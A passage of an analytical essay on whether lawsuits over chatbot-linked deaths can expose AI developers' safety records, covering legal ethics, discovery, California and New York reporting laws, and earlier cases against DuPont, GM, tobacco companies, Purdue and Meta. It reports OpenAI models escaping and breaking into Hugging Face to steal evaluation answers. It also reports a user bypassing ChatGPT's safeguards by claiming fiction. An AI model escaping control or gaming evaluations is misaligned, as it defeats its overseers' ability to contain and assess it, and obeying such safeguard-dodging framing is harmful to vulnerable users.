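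Supporters can reply by pointing to more than a shared launch date. In the Raines' complaint, as Ball describes it, Adam routinely got around ChatGPT's safeguards by saying his questions were for a story he hoped to write. Someone who wanted instructions for a pathogen could try the same excuse. Records of how OpenAI tested for this trick, and of what it did if it learned the trick worked, would therefore be relevant to both dangers, though records about flattery would not. Ball thinks many of the case's core issues, such as when a model should refuse a user's request and who decides, also trouble people who study more advanced AI.

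Even this overlap has limits, because a developer may put an extra filter on biological questions that does not cover suicide. A death alone is therefore not enough for lawyers or reporters to argue from one danger to the other. They also need to find a particular safeguard or decision that was supposed to prevent both.

### Whose case it is

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case offers the family a generous sum a week before trial, on condition that everything stays confidential. The family is exhausted and wants to accept, but a campaign group that has paid for the expert witnesses wants the minutes read aloud in open court.

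The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some version, settle the question in the family's favor:

- Rule 1.2 gives the client the decision whether to settle.
- Rule 1.7 applies when there is a significant risk that a lawyer's duties to someone else, or the lawyer's own interests, will limit what they do for the client. The lawyer may continue only if they reasonably believe they can still represent the client well and the client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.
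- Rule 1.8(f) lets an outsider pay the lawyer only if the client gives informed consent, the outsider does not interfere with the lawyer's judgment, and the client's confidences stay protected.
- Rule 5.4(c) forbids a lawyer to let whoever recommends, employs or pays them direct their professional judgment.

The lawyer must therefore take the offer to the family and accept it if they say so. Even if the family had promised the group that they would hold out for a trial, they could still change their minds.

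A group that only advises, as the Center for Humane Technology did for the Raines' lawyers, has less leverage than one that pays. But a client can still lose the privilege by showing the group privileged material, because the group is an outsider.

A campaign and its plaintiff can also differ over the value of losing. Ben Depoorter argues in *The Upside of Losing* (2013) that a social cause can benefit from defeat in court, and he identifies a conflict between the plaintiff's immediate interests and the long-term goals of whoever backs the case. A campaign group might be content to lose after a month of damaging testimony, even though the plaintiff would receive no compensation.

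Supporters can answer that some clients want what the campaigners want. Parents who have lost a child may care more about exposing the company than about money, and the same rules then protect their decision to refuse a settlement. When many families are suing, one family's settlement does not end the others' cases. A state attorney general does not represent a single family and can treat disclosure as a goal in itself, though states settle too. Conflict between client and campaigners is therefore most dangerous to a strategy that depends on one family's lawsuit.

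### What companies stop writing down

The threat of discovery may also lead companies to keep fewer records, leaving less evidence for lawsuits to bring out. The best evidence for this comes from data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. After an attack, a company routinely puts an outside lawyer in charge, who hires the investigators partly in the hope that their findings will be privileged.

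None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5 percent of cases. One lawyer said that when plaintiffs demand a report, "it's much easier to just say 'I'm sorry, we don't have one.'" Lawyers also often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and they strictly limited which of the company's employees saw the findings.

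Investigators also said they wrote fewer reports than they used to. Lawyers frequently mentioned two court rulings, *Capital One* and *Rutter's*, which had made them doubt that they could keep such reports from plaintiffs. The rulings made the reports easier to obtain, but may also have reduced how many are written. Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are or what causes them. Testing a model before launch also differs from investigating a past attack, because engineers need detailed test results to do their own work.

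Courts partly remedy this, because they often refuse to protect routine work just because a lawyer supervised it. The health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold security audits it had carried out before a breach, but the court did not allow it because the audits were a normal part of its business. An earlier ruling in the same litigation, quoted in Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), concerned investigators who were already at work when Premera hired outside lawyers. The judge found that the only change was that the investigators now reported to the lawyers and labeled their communications "privileged".

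An AI developer's pre-launch safety tests resemble Premera's audits, so routing them through a lawyer might do little to shield them from disclosure. But a court cannot order a company to hand over a memo that nobody wrote. In the hypothetical minutes, a cautious lawyer would advise the note-taker to leave out the line about the unfinished biological tests.

Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, found a more encouraging response to lawsuits among hospitals. *Introspection Through Litigation* (Schwartz 2015) explains that senior managers often do not know what their front-line staff know. A complaint may describe misconduct that no employee reported, discovery may turn up details that internal investigators missed, and the lawyers' briefs pull the evidence together. Her hospital research, which included 35 interviews and a survey of more than 400 people who manage risk and patient safety,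 found that most hospitals made some effort to learn from the suits against them. In a separate study of 26 law enforcement agencies, she found that few did.

Schwartz thinks an organization will learn from lawsuits only if it wants to improve, considers lawsuits a useful source of information, and has people to analyze them. A large AI developer surely has the people. It is harder to guess whether its executives want to hear that they launched a model too early when a competitor is about to release its next one. Schwartz also warns that very few injured people sue, and that damages depend more on how badly the plaintiff was hurt than on how badly the defendant behaved. Her findings are compatible with those of Schwarcz and colleagues, because a company could study its last lawsuit closely and still write less down before the next one.

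Kierans and colleagues claim that thorough records reduce a careful company's liability, and they cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good documentation of governance can do so. Their example of aviation software suggests a different lesson. Aviation standards require developers to document their work throughout the life of the software, and a company that has to keep records by law cannot protect itself by keeping none.

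### What statutes and insiders can reveal

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, creates some duties of this kind. Singer and colleagues describe it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, defined in a California State Assembly analysis of the bill as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the analysis, the bill sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. Developers must also publish a shorter report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

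Some of what the state receives stays out of public view. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They can submit these summaries confidentially. The statutory text on CounselStack requires the office to leave out of its incident reports to the legislature anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

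AI companies also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. SB 53 lets a developer put the required release report inside one, but the company decides how much further detail to give. Even so, system cards are a serious alternative to bridging suits for obtaining safety test results. A suicide victim's family could fight in court for years to get a model's biological test results and lose, while the developer may publish a summary of them on the day it releases the model. OpenAI has disclosed, without being sued for the information, that its models could help novices create biological threats.

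Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and notify the state within 72 hours of identifying a qualifying incident (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). They will also have to file disclosure statements and renew them every two years, and a state agency may consider further reporting rules (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). Legislators dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits.

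These laws got an early test when OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A state official told California legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, and three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and only if the incident demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The last condition was the hardest to meet, because the break-in injured nobody and did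 limited financial damage. Even a mandatory report would have needed little more than a date and a brief summary.

OpenAI disclosed the incident itself and gave outside investigators access. But Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their review covered 18 days from late June, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. A negligence plaintiff would first ask what the company knew in May and why it carried on. The review's failure to cover those questions is the supporters' best reply to the claim that other routes make lawsuits unnecessary. However, government investigators could ask the same questions, and California's attorney general has announced an investigation.

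A whistleblower could provide such evidence faster than any lawsuit by taking the launch minutes to the attorney general, with no argument over relevance or cost. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law has no systematic way to check that companies comply, so enforcement depends on whistleblowers, the press and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who report certain catastrophic dangers or violations of the act, but it does not require anyone to come forward. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product manager at the launch meeting might have to rely on other laws.

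California is revising its approach. In September 2026 Newsom responded to the rogue AI incidents by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). OpenAI has also asked the state to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But reporting laws can discourage record-keeping too. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and no law sets a minimum for those assessments, it has a reason to do them badly or skip them.

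Ball would give up some lawsuits in exchange for regular inspections. Under his proposal, developers could opt into oversight by government-licensed private bodies, which would audit them about once a year. In return, developers would not be liable in tort for other people's misuse of their models unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Auditors could examine biological tests that a suicide victim's family would probably never see, but the public would learn of the findings only if someone published them. The exceptions would still allow a misuse suit over a launch that executives recklessly rushed. But the plaintiff would have to allege facts showing recklessness before discovery could produce the records that might prove it.

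## What earlier suits over narrow injuries revealed

Plaintiffs have used small cases to expose large dangers before. A farmer's suit over dead cattle led to evidence about a chemical in the drinking water of 70,000 people, and a suit over one driver's death helped trigger the recall of 2.6 million cars. Supporters of bridging suits have good reason to cite these results, but their relevance to catastrophic AI risk depends on how different the danger in the documents was from the harm the plaintiff sued over.

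### Dead cattle and a chemical in the water

Wilbur Tennant raised cattle near Parkersburg, West Virginia, next to a landfill where the chemical company DuPont dumped waste from a nearby factory. His cows were dying, and in the summer of 1999 his lawyer, Robert Bilott, sued DuPont in federal court. The case went badly at first, according to Rich (2016) in the *New York Times Magazine*. Six veterinarians, half chosen by DuPont and half by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), blamed the Tennants for feeding and treating their animals poorly. Bilott requested DuPont's records on the landfill and found nothing in them to explain the deaths.

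Bilott then learned of PFOA, a chemical DuPont used to make Teflon, and asked the company for all its documents on it. DuPont refused, but a judge ordered it to comply, and it handed over more than 110,000 pages, some of them half a century old. Bilott learned from them that DuPont had put thousands of tons of PFOA sludge in the landfill and had measured an extraordinarily high concentration of PFOA in the creek that ran through the Tennants' land.

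That was enough for the cattle case, but the boxes also held studies of people. In 1981, after the supplier 3M found that PFOA caused birth defects in rats, DuPont tested seven babies of women who worked in its Teflon division and found that two had eye defects. DuPont knew by 1984 that PFOA was in the local water supply, and in 1991 it found PFOA in one district's water at three times the company's internal safety limit. These records were clearly relevant to a case about cows, because the Tennants had to show that PFOA was poisonous, and evidence from rats, dogs or factory workers could help them do it.

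In March 2001, before the Tennants' settlement was final, Bilott sent regulators a 972-page letter with 136 exhibits. Without this step, the documents might have gone no further than the Tennants' case. The Intercept reports that the packages held more than 100 documents from discovery in that case. DuPont asked a federal court for a gag order to stop him from giving the government what he had found, and the court refused. Bilott also confirmed to the EPA that DuPont claimed no confidentiality over one set of papers he had supplied and that no protective order restricted their use.

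The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a chemical company to report evidence of a substantial risk immediately. Yet Nakayama (2005), the EPA's head of enforcement, wrote in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* that the agency had not known about DuPont's 1981 data on pregnant workers until Bilott, a cattle farmer's lawyer, sent them. The data were the first direct evidence that PFOA passes from a human mother to her fetus. When the EPA asked DuPont in 1997 for its toxicological information on PFOA, DuPont replied without mentioning them. This is the best historical evidence that reporting laws such as California's SB 53 do not make lawsuits unnecessary, because a company can break such a law for twenty years if nobody outside knows what it has failed to report.

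DuPont (2001) denied concealing anything. It told the EPA that PFOA was harmless at the levels found in the community, and that it had given information to regulators and the local water district about 50 times since 1951. The EPA brought a case anyway. Nakayama calculated a theoretical maximum penalty of $183.8 million for withholding the 1981 data alone, but thought DuPont had several arguments that might reduce it, including the statute of limitations. The EPA (2005) settled all eight counts for a $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million in environmental projects, without requiring DuPont to admit liability. The penalty was the largest civil administrative penalty in the agency's history, but Rich puts the settlement's total at less than 2 percent of DuPont's profits from PFOA that year. According to the Center for Public Integrity, DuPont later paid the EPA another $3.3 million for failing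 to report possible risks from its chemicals, so the first penalty seems to have deterred it less than the agency hoped.

The lawsuits later produced evidence that had not been in anyone's files. Bilott brought a class action for the people who drank the water, and in 2004 DuPont agreed to pay $70 million, install filters and fund an independent health study. Nearly 70,000 people gave blood. The study cost DuPont $33 million. Its scientists began reporting in December 2011 and eventually found a "probable link" between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont stopped making and using PFOA in 2013. The EPA did not set an enforceable national limit for it in drinking water until 2024, a quarter-century after Tennant sued.

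### One death and a changed ignition switch

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in March 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt spun on a wet road near Atlanta and another car hit it. The police at first thought she had been driving too fast. Krisher, in *Georgia lawsuit still causing trouble for GM*, describes how Lance Cooper, the lawyer for Melton's parents, came to suspect the ignition switch. The car's sensors showed that the switch had slipped out of the "run" position just before the crash. When that happens, the engine stalls, the driver loses power steering and power brakes, and the airbags stop working. General Motors (GM) gave Cooper documents showing that its engineers had known for years how easily the switch could slip. The company had told dealers how to fix the problem, but only for customers who complained.

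Cooper's engineering expert then took several switches apart and found that GM had fitted a stiffer one to later cars. The lead designer, Ray DeGiorgio, said under oath that he knew nothing about the change, but he had approved it in 2006 and kept the old part number, which made the change almost impossible to trace.

GM's own safety staff had been trying to work out why older Cobalts had such a different accident record from newer ones. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told the Senate that they understood only when the plaintiff's expert compared the parts. Valukas was a lawyer GM had hired to investigate the delay, and GM had reason to prefer a finding of confusion to one of a cover-up, but he criticized the company. After the expert's discovery, GM took another ten months to recall the cars. If Valukas was right, the lawsuit brought out a fact that most of the people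 responsible for safety at GM did not know. An expert for a family suing an AI developer might do something similar by testing the model, if the developer still had the version their relative had used.

The case also shows how discovery can fail. Cooper never received the form that DeGiorgio had signed, although he says a judge ordered GM to produce it. The Meltons settled without it for $5 million in the fall of 2013. Congress obtained the form the next year from Delphi, the company that made the switch, and Valukas found another copy in GM's files. The Meltons sued again, alleging that GM had tricked them into settling, and their lawyers said they wanted a trial to find out what had happened. But in March 2015 the Meltons settled a second time, on confidential terms, according to Claims Journal (2015).

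By then the evidence had also reached federal prosecutors. The Justice Department (2015) charged GM with hiding the defect from its regulator and the public from the spring of 2012 to February 2014. GM avoided a trial by forfeiting $900 million and accepting an independent monitor for three years. One of the monitor's tasks was to check whether GM passed the allegations in lawsuits on to the employees who decided on recalls. Joanna Schwartz found that hospitals often try to learn from the suits against them, but prosecutors evidently thought GM needed supervision to do so.

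GM may have had an earlier chance to learn of the ignition defect. In their second complaint (2014), the Meltons described the death of Amber Rose, a sixteen-year-old whose Cobalt hit a tree in July 2005. They alleged that GM investigated and learned that her ignition had been in the wrong position and that her airbag should have opened. They believed GM then reached a confidential settlement with her mother. If this is true, GM closed a case containing the essential clue more than four years before Brooke Melton's crash.

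The Meltons uncovered evidence about the same switch that had killed their daughter, and the other victims had died in much the same way. The wider consequences are more relevant to a bridging suit. GM reviewed its other safety problems in 2014 and recalled roughly 30 million vehicles that year, many for defects unrelated to ignition switches. These recalls are some evidence that a company careless about one danger is careless about others, though a company under investigation by Congress will also recall cars it would once have left alone.

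### From one smoker to a public archive

Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who had smoked for about forty years, sued three cigarette makers in 1983 and died of lung cancer the following year. Her family continued the suit, and their lawyers won access to internal company papers. The lawyers then had to fight the companies over whether they could show the papers to anyone outside the case. At the trial in 1988, jurors heard that one of the companies, Liggett, had developed a cigarette that caused fewer tumors in mice and had never sold it. The jury awarded Cipollone's husband $400,000, the first damages an American jury had awarded against a tobacco company over a smoker's death.

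The family never collected. An appeals court threw out the verdict, and in 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocked only some of their claims. They could have had another trial, but their lawyers had already spent far more than the jury had awarded, and the family dropped the case.

Minnesota had more money and a broader claim. In 1994 the state and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, sued the tobacco companies for consumer fraud and antitrust violations, and sought the cost of treating smokers. The plaintiffs had to prove what the whole industry had done over decades, and they obtained more than 30 million pages of documents. The companies claimed privilege over many of the most sensitive ones. The judge found evidence that the companies had used their lawyers to help deceive the public, and ordered them to release tens of thousands of the documents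 they had withheld.

The companies settled in May 1998, near the end of the trial, for more than $6 billion and agreed to open their document warehouses to the public. Later that year, a national settlement with 46 states required the companies to put documents online. The University of California, San Francisco, now runs an archive of millions of these documents. Researchers have used it to study subjects well beyond the illnesses of individual smokers, including how the industry recruited teenagers and tried to discredit research on secondhand smoke.

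Some of the best-known tobacco papers came from a leak rather than from discovery. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages, and by 1994 the copies had reached reporters, Congress and academics. The leak gave later plaintiffs a good idea of what to ask for in discovery.

The contrast between the two cases favors suits by states. Cipollone's family had to prove what caused one smoker's cancer and had to give up when the money ran out. Minnesota could bring forty years of the industry's conduct into the case, fund the litigation, and insist on public access to the documents as a condition of settling. Even so, the archive came fifteen years after Cipollone's complaint.

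### OxyContin and the documents that stayed sealed

A state can also agree to secrecy. West Virginia sued Purdue Pharma in 2001, alleging that the company's marketing of the painkiller OxyContin had misled doctors about the risk of addiction. Purdue settled for $10 million in 2004, just before trial, and much of the evidence remained under seal.

Kentucky brought a similar suit in 2007. Its lawyers collected about 17 million pages and in 2015 took sworn testimony from Richard Sackler, a former president of Purdue and a member of the family that owned it. That December the state settled for $24 million and agreed to destroy its copies of the documents. Some of the papers survived under seal in a county courthouse. In 2016 the health news organization STAT asked the court to release them. Purdue fought the request through the appeals courts, and the papers became public in 2019.

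About 14,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses in 2004 and nearly 50,000 in 2019. Heroin and illegally made fentanyl account for most of the increase, and some of the facts about OxyContin were public by 2007, when a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the drug. Nobody knows how many people would have lived if West Virginia had published its evidence. But doctors kept prescribing OxyContin throughout those years without having seen that evidence, and officials and lawyers in other states had to start over without it.

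This is the most worrying precedent for a bridging suit. The plaintiffs had a strong claim, overcame the company's objections and obtained the documents, then gave them up for sums that were small even by the standards of the time. Minnesota's attorney general had treated the tobacco papers as part of what the state won, but his counterparts in Kentucky let Purdue's documents be destroyed.

### What social media companies knew

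The litigation over teenagers and social media is the nearest precedent to the AI cases in both time and technology. According to *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026), the states began investigating Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. The reports relied on internal research that a former employee had taken with her and leaked. Twenty-nine states sued in 2023, and families and school districts brought thousands of suits of their own.

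In a brief that became public in November 2025, lawyers for the school districts used evidence from discovery to describe a study Meta had begun in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and Meta ended the project without publishing the result. Meta replied that the study's method was flawed. The lawyers also quoted a former head of safety at Instagram, who had testified that when she joined, an account could break the rules on prostitution and sexual solicitation sixteen times before the company suspended it. Meta disputed the lawyers' account of its policies.

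The testimony about solicitation is unusual among these precedents because compulsive scrolling and sexual exploitation are harms with different causes. Both came up in one case because the school districts were suing over how Meta treated children in general. A family suing only over their daughter's depression might have had trouble getting that testimony.

Juries began to rule in March 2026. One in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Another in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million for failing to protect children from exploitation. The other states' case went to trial in federal court in Oakland on August 18. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), jurors in the first week heard from Adam Mosseri, the head of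 Instagram, and from current and former employees who had studied how teenagers used the tools meant to curb problematic use. The states expected to call Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but Meta settled on August 26, so he did not have to testify.

Meta agreed to pay $12.19 billion over ten years, or $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms. It did not admit wrongdoing, and state officials called the deal the biggest win for consumer protection since the tobacco settlements, according to News From The States. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which a court still had to approve. Users under 18 are limited by default to two hours a day and blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. An independent auditor gets wide access to information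 and may take concerns to the attorneys general.

California's summary of the terms includes no public archive like Minnesota's. The auditor may be more useful than an archive because it can see what the company is doing now as well as records of what it used to do. But the auditor reports on whether Meta is following this agreement. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified at the trial, told Ortutay and colleagues that the agreement lets Meta define harm. If an AI developer settled a group of suicide cases on similar terms, the auditor would presumably study self-harm safeguards and have no reason to ask about pathogens.

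### How far the comparison with AI holds

In nearly all of these cases, the hidden knowledge concerned the product that had injured the plaintiff, and usually the same kind of injury. The plaintiffs uncovered harm to many victims because they needed broader evidence to prove their own cases. Proving that PFOA had killed Tennant's cows required evidence of what PFOA does to living things, and proving that Brooke Melton's switch was defective required looking at other switches. A bridging suit has to uncover evidence about a different kind of harm, and a family suing over a suicide does not need that evidence for its case.

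A supporter could object that an AI model resembles PFOA because it is a single product with many effects. If a judge could order DuPont to hand over everything it had on one chemical, another could order a developer to hand over everything it has on one model. I think this is the best argument anyone can draw from the Tennant case, but it fails for most biological tests.

Findings about a rat's liver are evidence about a cow's because the same molecule acts on both, but a model's biological test results have no such link to a suicide. The comparison works better for a safeguard that covers both suicide and biological risks, such as one against users who claim to be writing a story, the excuse described in the Raines' complaint. Records of that safeguard would be relevant in the way that DuPont's animal studies were.

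The harms in these cases had also already happened. DuPont's files recorded PFOA in workers' blood, and GM's recorded crashes. When the companies disputed what the evidence meant, outsiders could check, as the scientists did with blood from nearly 70,000 people. Nobody can check a catastrophe this way before it occurs, so an AI developer's files would contain only test scores and executives' guesses about what they implied, and experts could go on disagreeing about them even after reading them. Disclosure also came late in every case, after people or animals had died, but it could still prevent more injuries of the same kind. Disclosure after a first catastrophe may come too late to prevent the harm that matters most.

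The precedents give more reason to hope that lawsuits will reveal how a company makes decisions. The Meltons alleged that GM considered a redesigned key in 2005, at a cost of about 57 cents a part, and closed the inquiry without acting. DuPont's staff argued over whether to tell people about their water, and the company did not tell them. The AI equivalent is the minutes of a launch meeting. Given these precedents, a family's lawyers have fair reason to expect to obtain such minutes, but much less reason to expect biological test results.

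The earlier cases can't be used to estimate how likely a new suit is to succeed, because people remember them for what came out. Tennant found Bilott only because some neighbors remembered Bilott's grandmother. Bilott happened to know the chemical industry from defending it, and his firm let him spend years on the case. Magazines don't profile lawyers who read 110,000 pages and find that the company behaved responsibly, so lawsuits look more revealing than they are. When a lawyer finds something terrible and the case settles in secret, the public never hears about it, and companies seem more candid than they are. Estimating the odds would require counting all the suits of a given kind, including those that ended quietly.

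Lawsuits also tend to bring out evidence slowly. Bilott's letter reached regulators less than two years after he sued, which was fast. GM recalled its cars almost four years after Brooke Melton died, and the tobacco and OxyContin papers took far longer to become public. AI developers now release new models every few months, so by the time anyone outside the company read the launch minutes, the model they concerned would probably be out of use, though the executives who approved it might well still be approving others.

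## Suits over deaths linked to chatbots

The lawsuits most likely to bring out an AI developer's launch records concern people who died or became seriously ill after long conversations with a chatbot. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) counts more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms, and reports that lawyers filed another 30 on one day in September 2026. Most of the suits involve ChatGPT.

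### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Most of the families claim that the chatbot's design was defective and that its maker was negligent and failed to warn users of the danger. Many of the cases are in California, whose courts use two tests for a defective design. Under one, the consumer expectations test, jurors decide whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. Adam Raine's parents rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). It requires hardly any evidence from inside the company, because jurors can compare what the chatbot wrote with what its users had reason to expect.

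Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design helped cause the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was practical and affordable at the time. A family can therefore ask what alternatives the engineers considered. If a manager decided against having the chatbot end conversations about suicide because people would use the app less, the family's lawyers would want that manager's emails.

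A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew about the danger, or could have known from the science of the time, so users' complaints and the company's own counts of troubling conversations are relevant. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose fifteen-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026, says his son would not have used ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk.

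In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. The company's launch schedule and its safety staff's objections matter most to such a claim.

California's rules on punitive damages give lawyers another reason to trace decisions to a company's leaders. The plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and a conscious disregard for other people's safety can count as malice. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed the misconduct, authorized it or approved it afterward. Proof that an executive heard an engineer's doubts and went ahead is therefore much more useful than proof of the doubts alone.

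Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. Courts have often treated a suicide as the person's own independent act, which relieves others of responsibility, though they make exceptions. eDiscovery Today's *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability* describes another difficulty: developers often can't tell exactly why a language model gave a particular answer, so a plaintiff may struggle to blame a specific design flaw. One commenter replied that a carmaker could hardly defend itself by saying it didn't know which of its cars would explode.

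### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four and a half months after their son Adam died. They claimed wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. According to figures from the complaint, reported in Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own systems identified 377 messages with self-harm content. If that is right, the company had software that could detect the danger while Adam was alive, though this does not prove that any employee saw the results.

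The Raines also allege that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their argument that the company already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. The comparison helps show that a safer design was practical, and it makes a safeguard against a different harm relevant to a suicide case. A family could make the same argument about OpenAI's safeguards against biological weapons. But the family's lawyers would want to show that those safeguards worked well, while someone looking for evidence of catastrophic risk would hope to find that they didn't.

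The original complaint emphasized the rushed launch of GPT-4o, but the Raines requested narrower changes. The Los Angeles Times (2025) lists age verification, parental controls, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. A court could order all of these without changing how OpenAI tests for any other danger.

On October 22, 2025, the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on suicide. According to TIME, OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before GPT-4o's release, new guidance said it "should not change or quit the conversation", while also forbidding it to encourage self-harm. The family alleges that about two months before Adam died, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its Model Spec's list of content the model was not allowed to produce, according to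 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025).

The family's lawyers say OpenAI made these changes to keep people using ChatGPT. *News Alert* (2025), a one-page summary of the amended complaint, explains that the family now accuses the company of intentional misconduct, not just reckless indifference. OpenAI has a plausible innocent explanation for the first change, because abandoning a suicidal person mid-conversation could also be dangerous. Internal messages about the changes could show the company's motive, and the new allegations give the family good reason to ask for them.

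The amendment probably strengthens the Raines' case. GPT-4o had been out for eleven months when Adam died, so OpenAI can argue that it had plenty of time to correct anything its testers missed before the launch. The February 2025 change was much closer to his death and concerned suicide, the subject he was discussing. But the amendment makes the case less useful for learning about catastrophic risk, because it moves attention from the launch to rules that concern only suicide. The Raines also found these changes in OpenAI's policy documents, without discovery.

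In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, including his efforts to get around its safeguards. It said that he had thought about suicide for years before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said the family had quoted his chats selectively and that its response contained "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances.

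Because OpenAI argues that Adam's death had other causes, it can use discovery to ask his family for his medical history and his messages to friends. It has also requested records of his memorial service. Parents who sue to expose a company's secrets may have to disclose a lot of private information about their family, which makes a settlement more tempting.

The Raines asked for a jury trial. A judge paused their case in February 2026 when he joined it to others against OpenAI. No trial date appears to have been public by early December.

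### The *Garcia* ruling on products and speech

OpenAI argues that product liability law does not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. The most important ruling against that position comes from a suit over Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son died by suicide after what she describes as an addiction to the app, as Winston & Strawn explain. She sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024.

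In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in its design, such as failing to confirm users' ages, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Character.AI had also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

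The ruling has limited force because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, her decision does not bind judges in California, and a settlement later ended the case. But she also let Garcia pursue claims against Google. According to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group whose lawyers represented Garcia, the judge found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and actually knew about the product's dangers. A plaintiff with such a claim can ask for the partner's internal assessments as well as the developer's, which matters because one company may not hold all the evidence.

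Conway's distinction between design and ideas could make it harder to win a suit over dangerous knowledge. In 1991, a federal appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in an encyclopedia of mushrooms, after two people relied on the book, ate the wrong mushrooms, and needed liver transplants. A model that accurately explains how to grow a pathogen looks more like that encyclopedia than like an app that fails to check ages. A plaintiff would do better to challenge the lack of a filter, as a design choice, than the explanation itself. Records of how any filter performed would then be relevant, but tests of how much biology the model knows might not be.

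### California's coordinated proceeding

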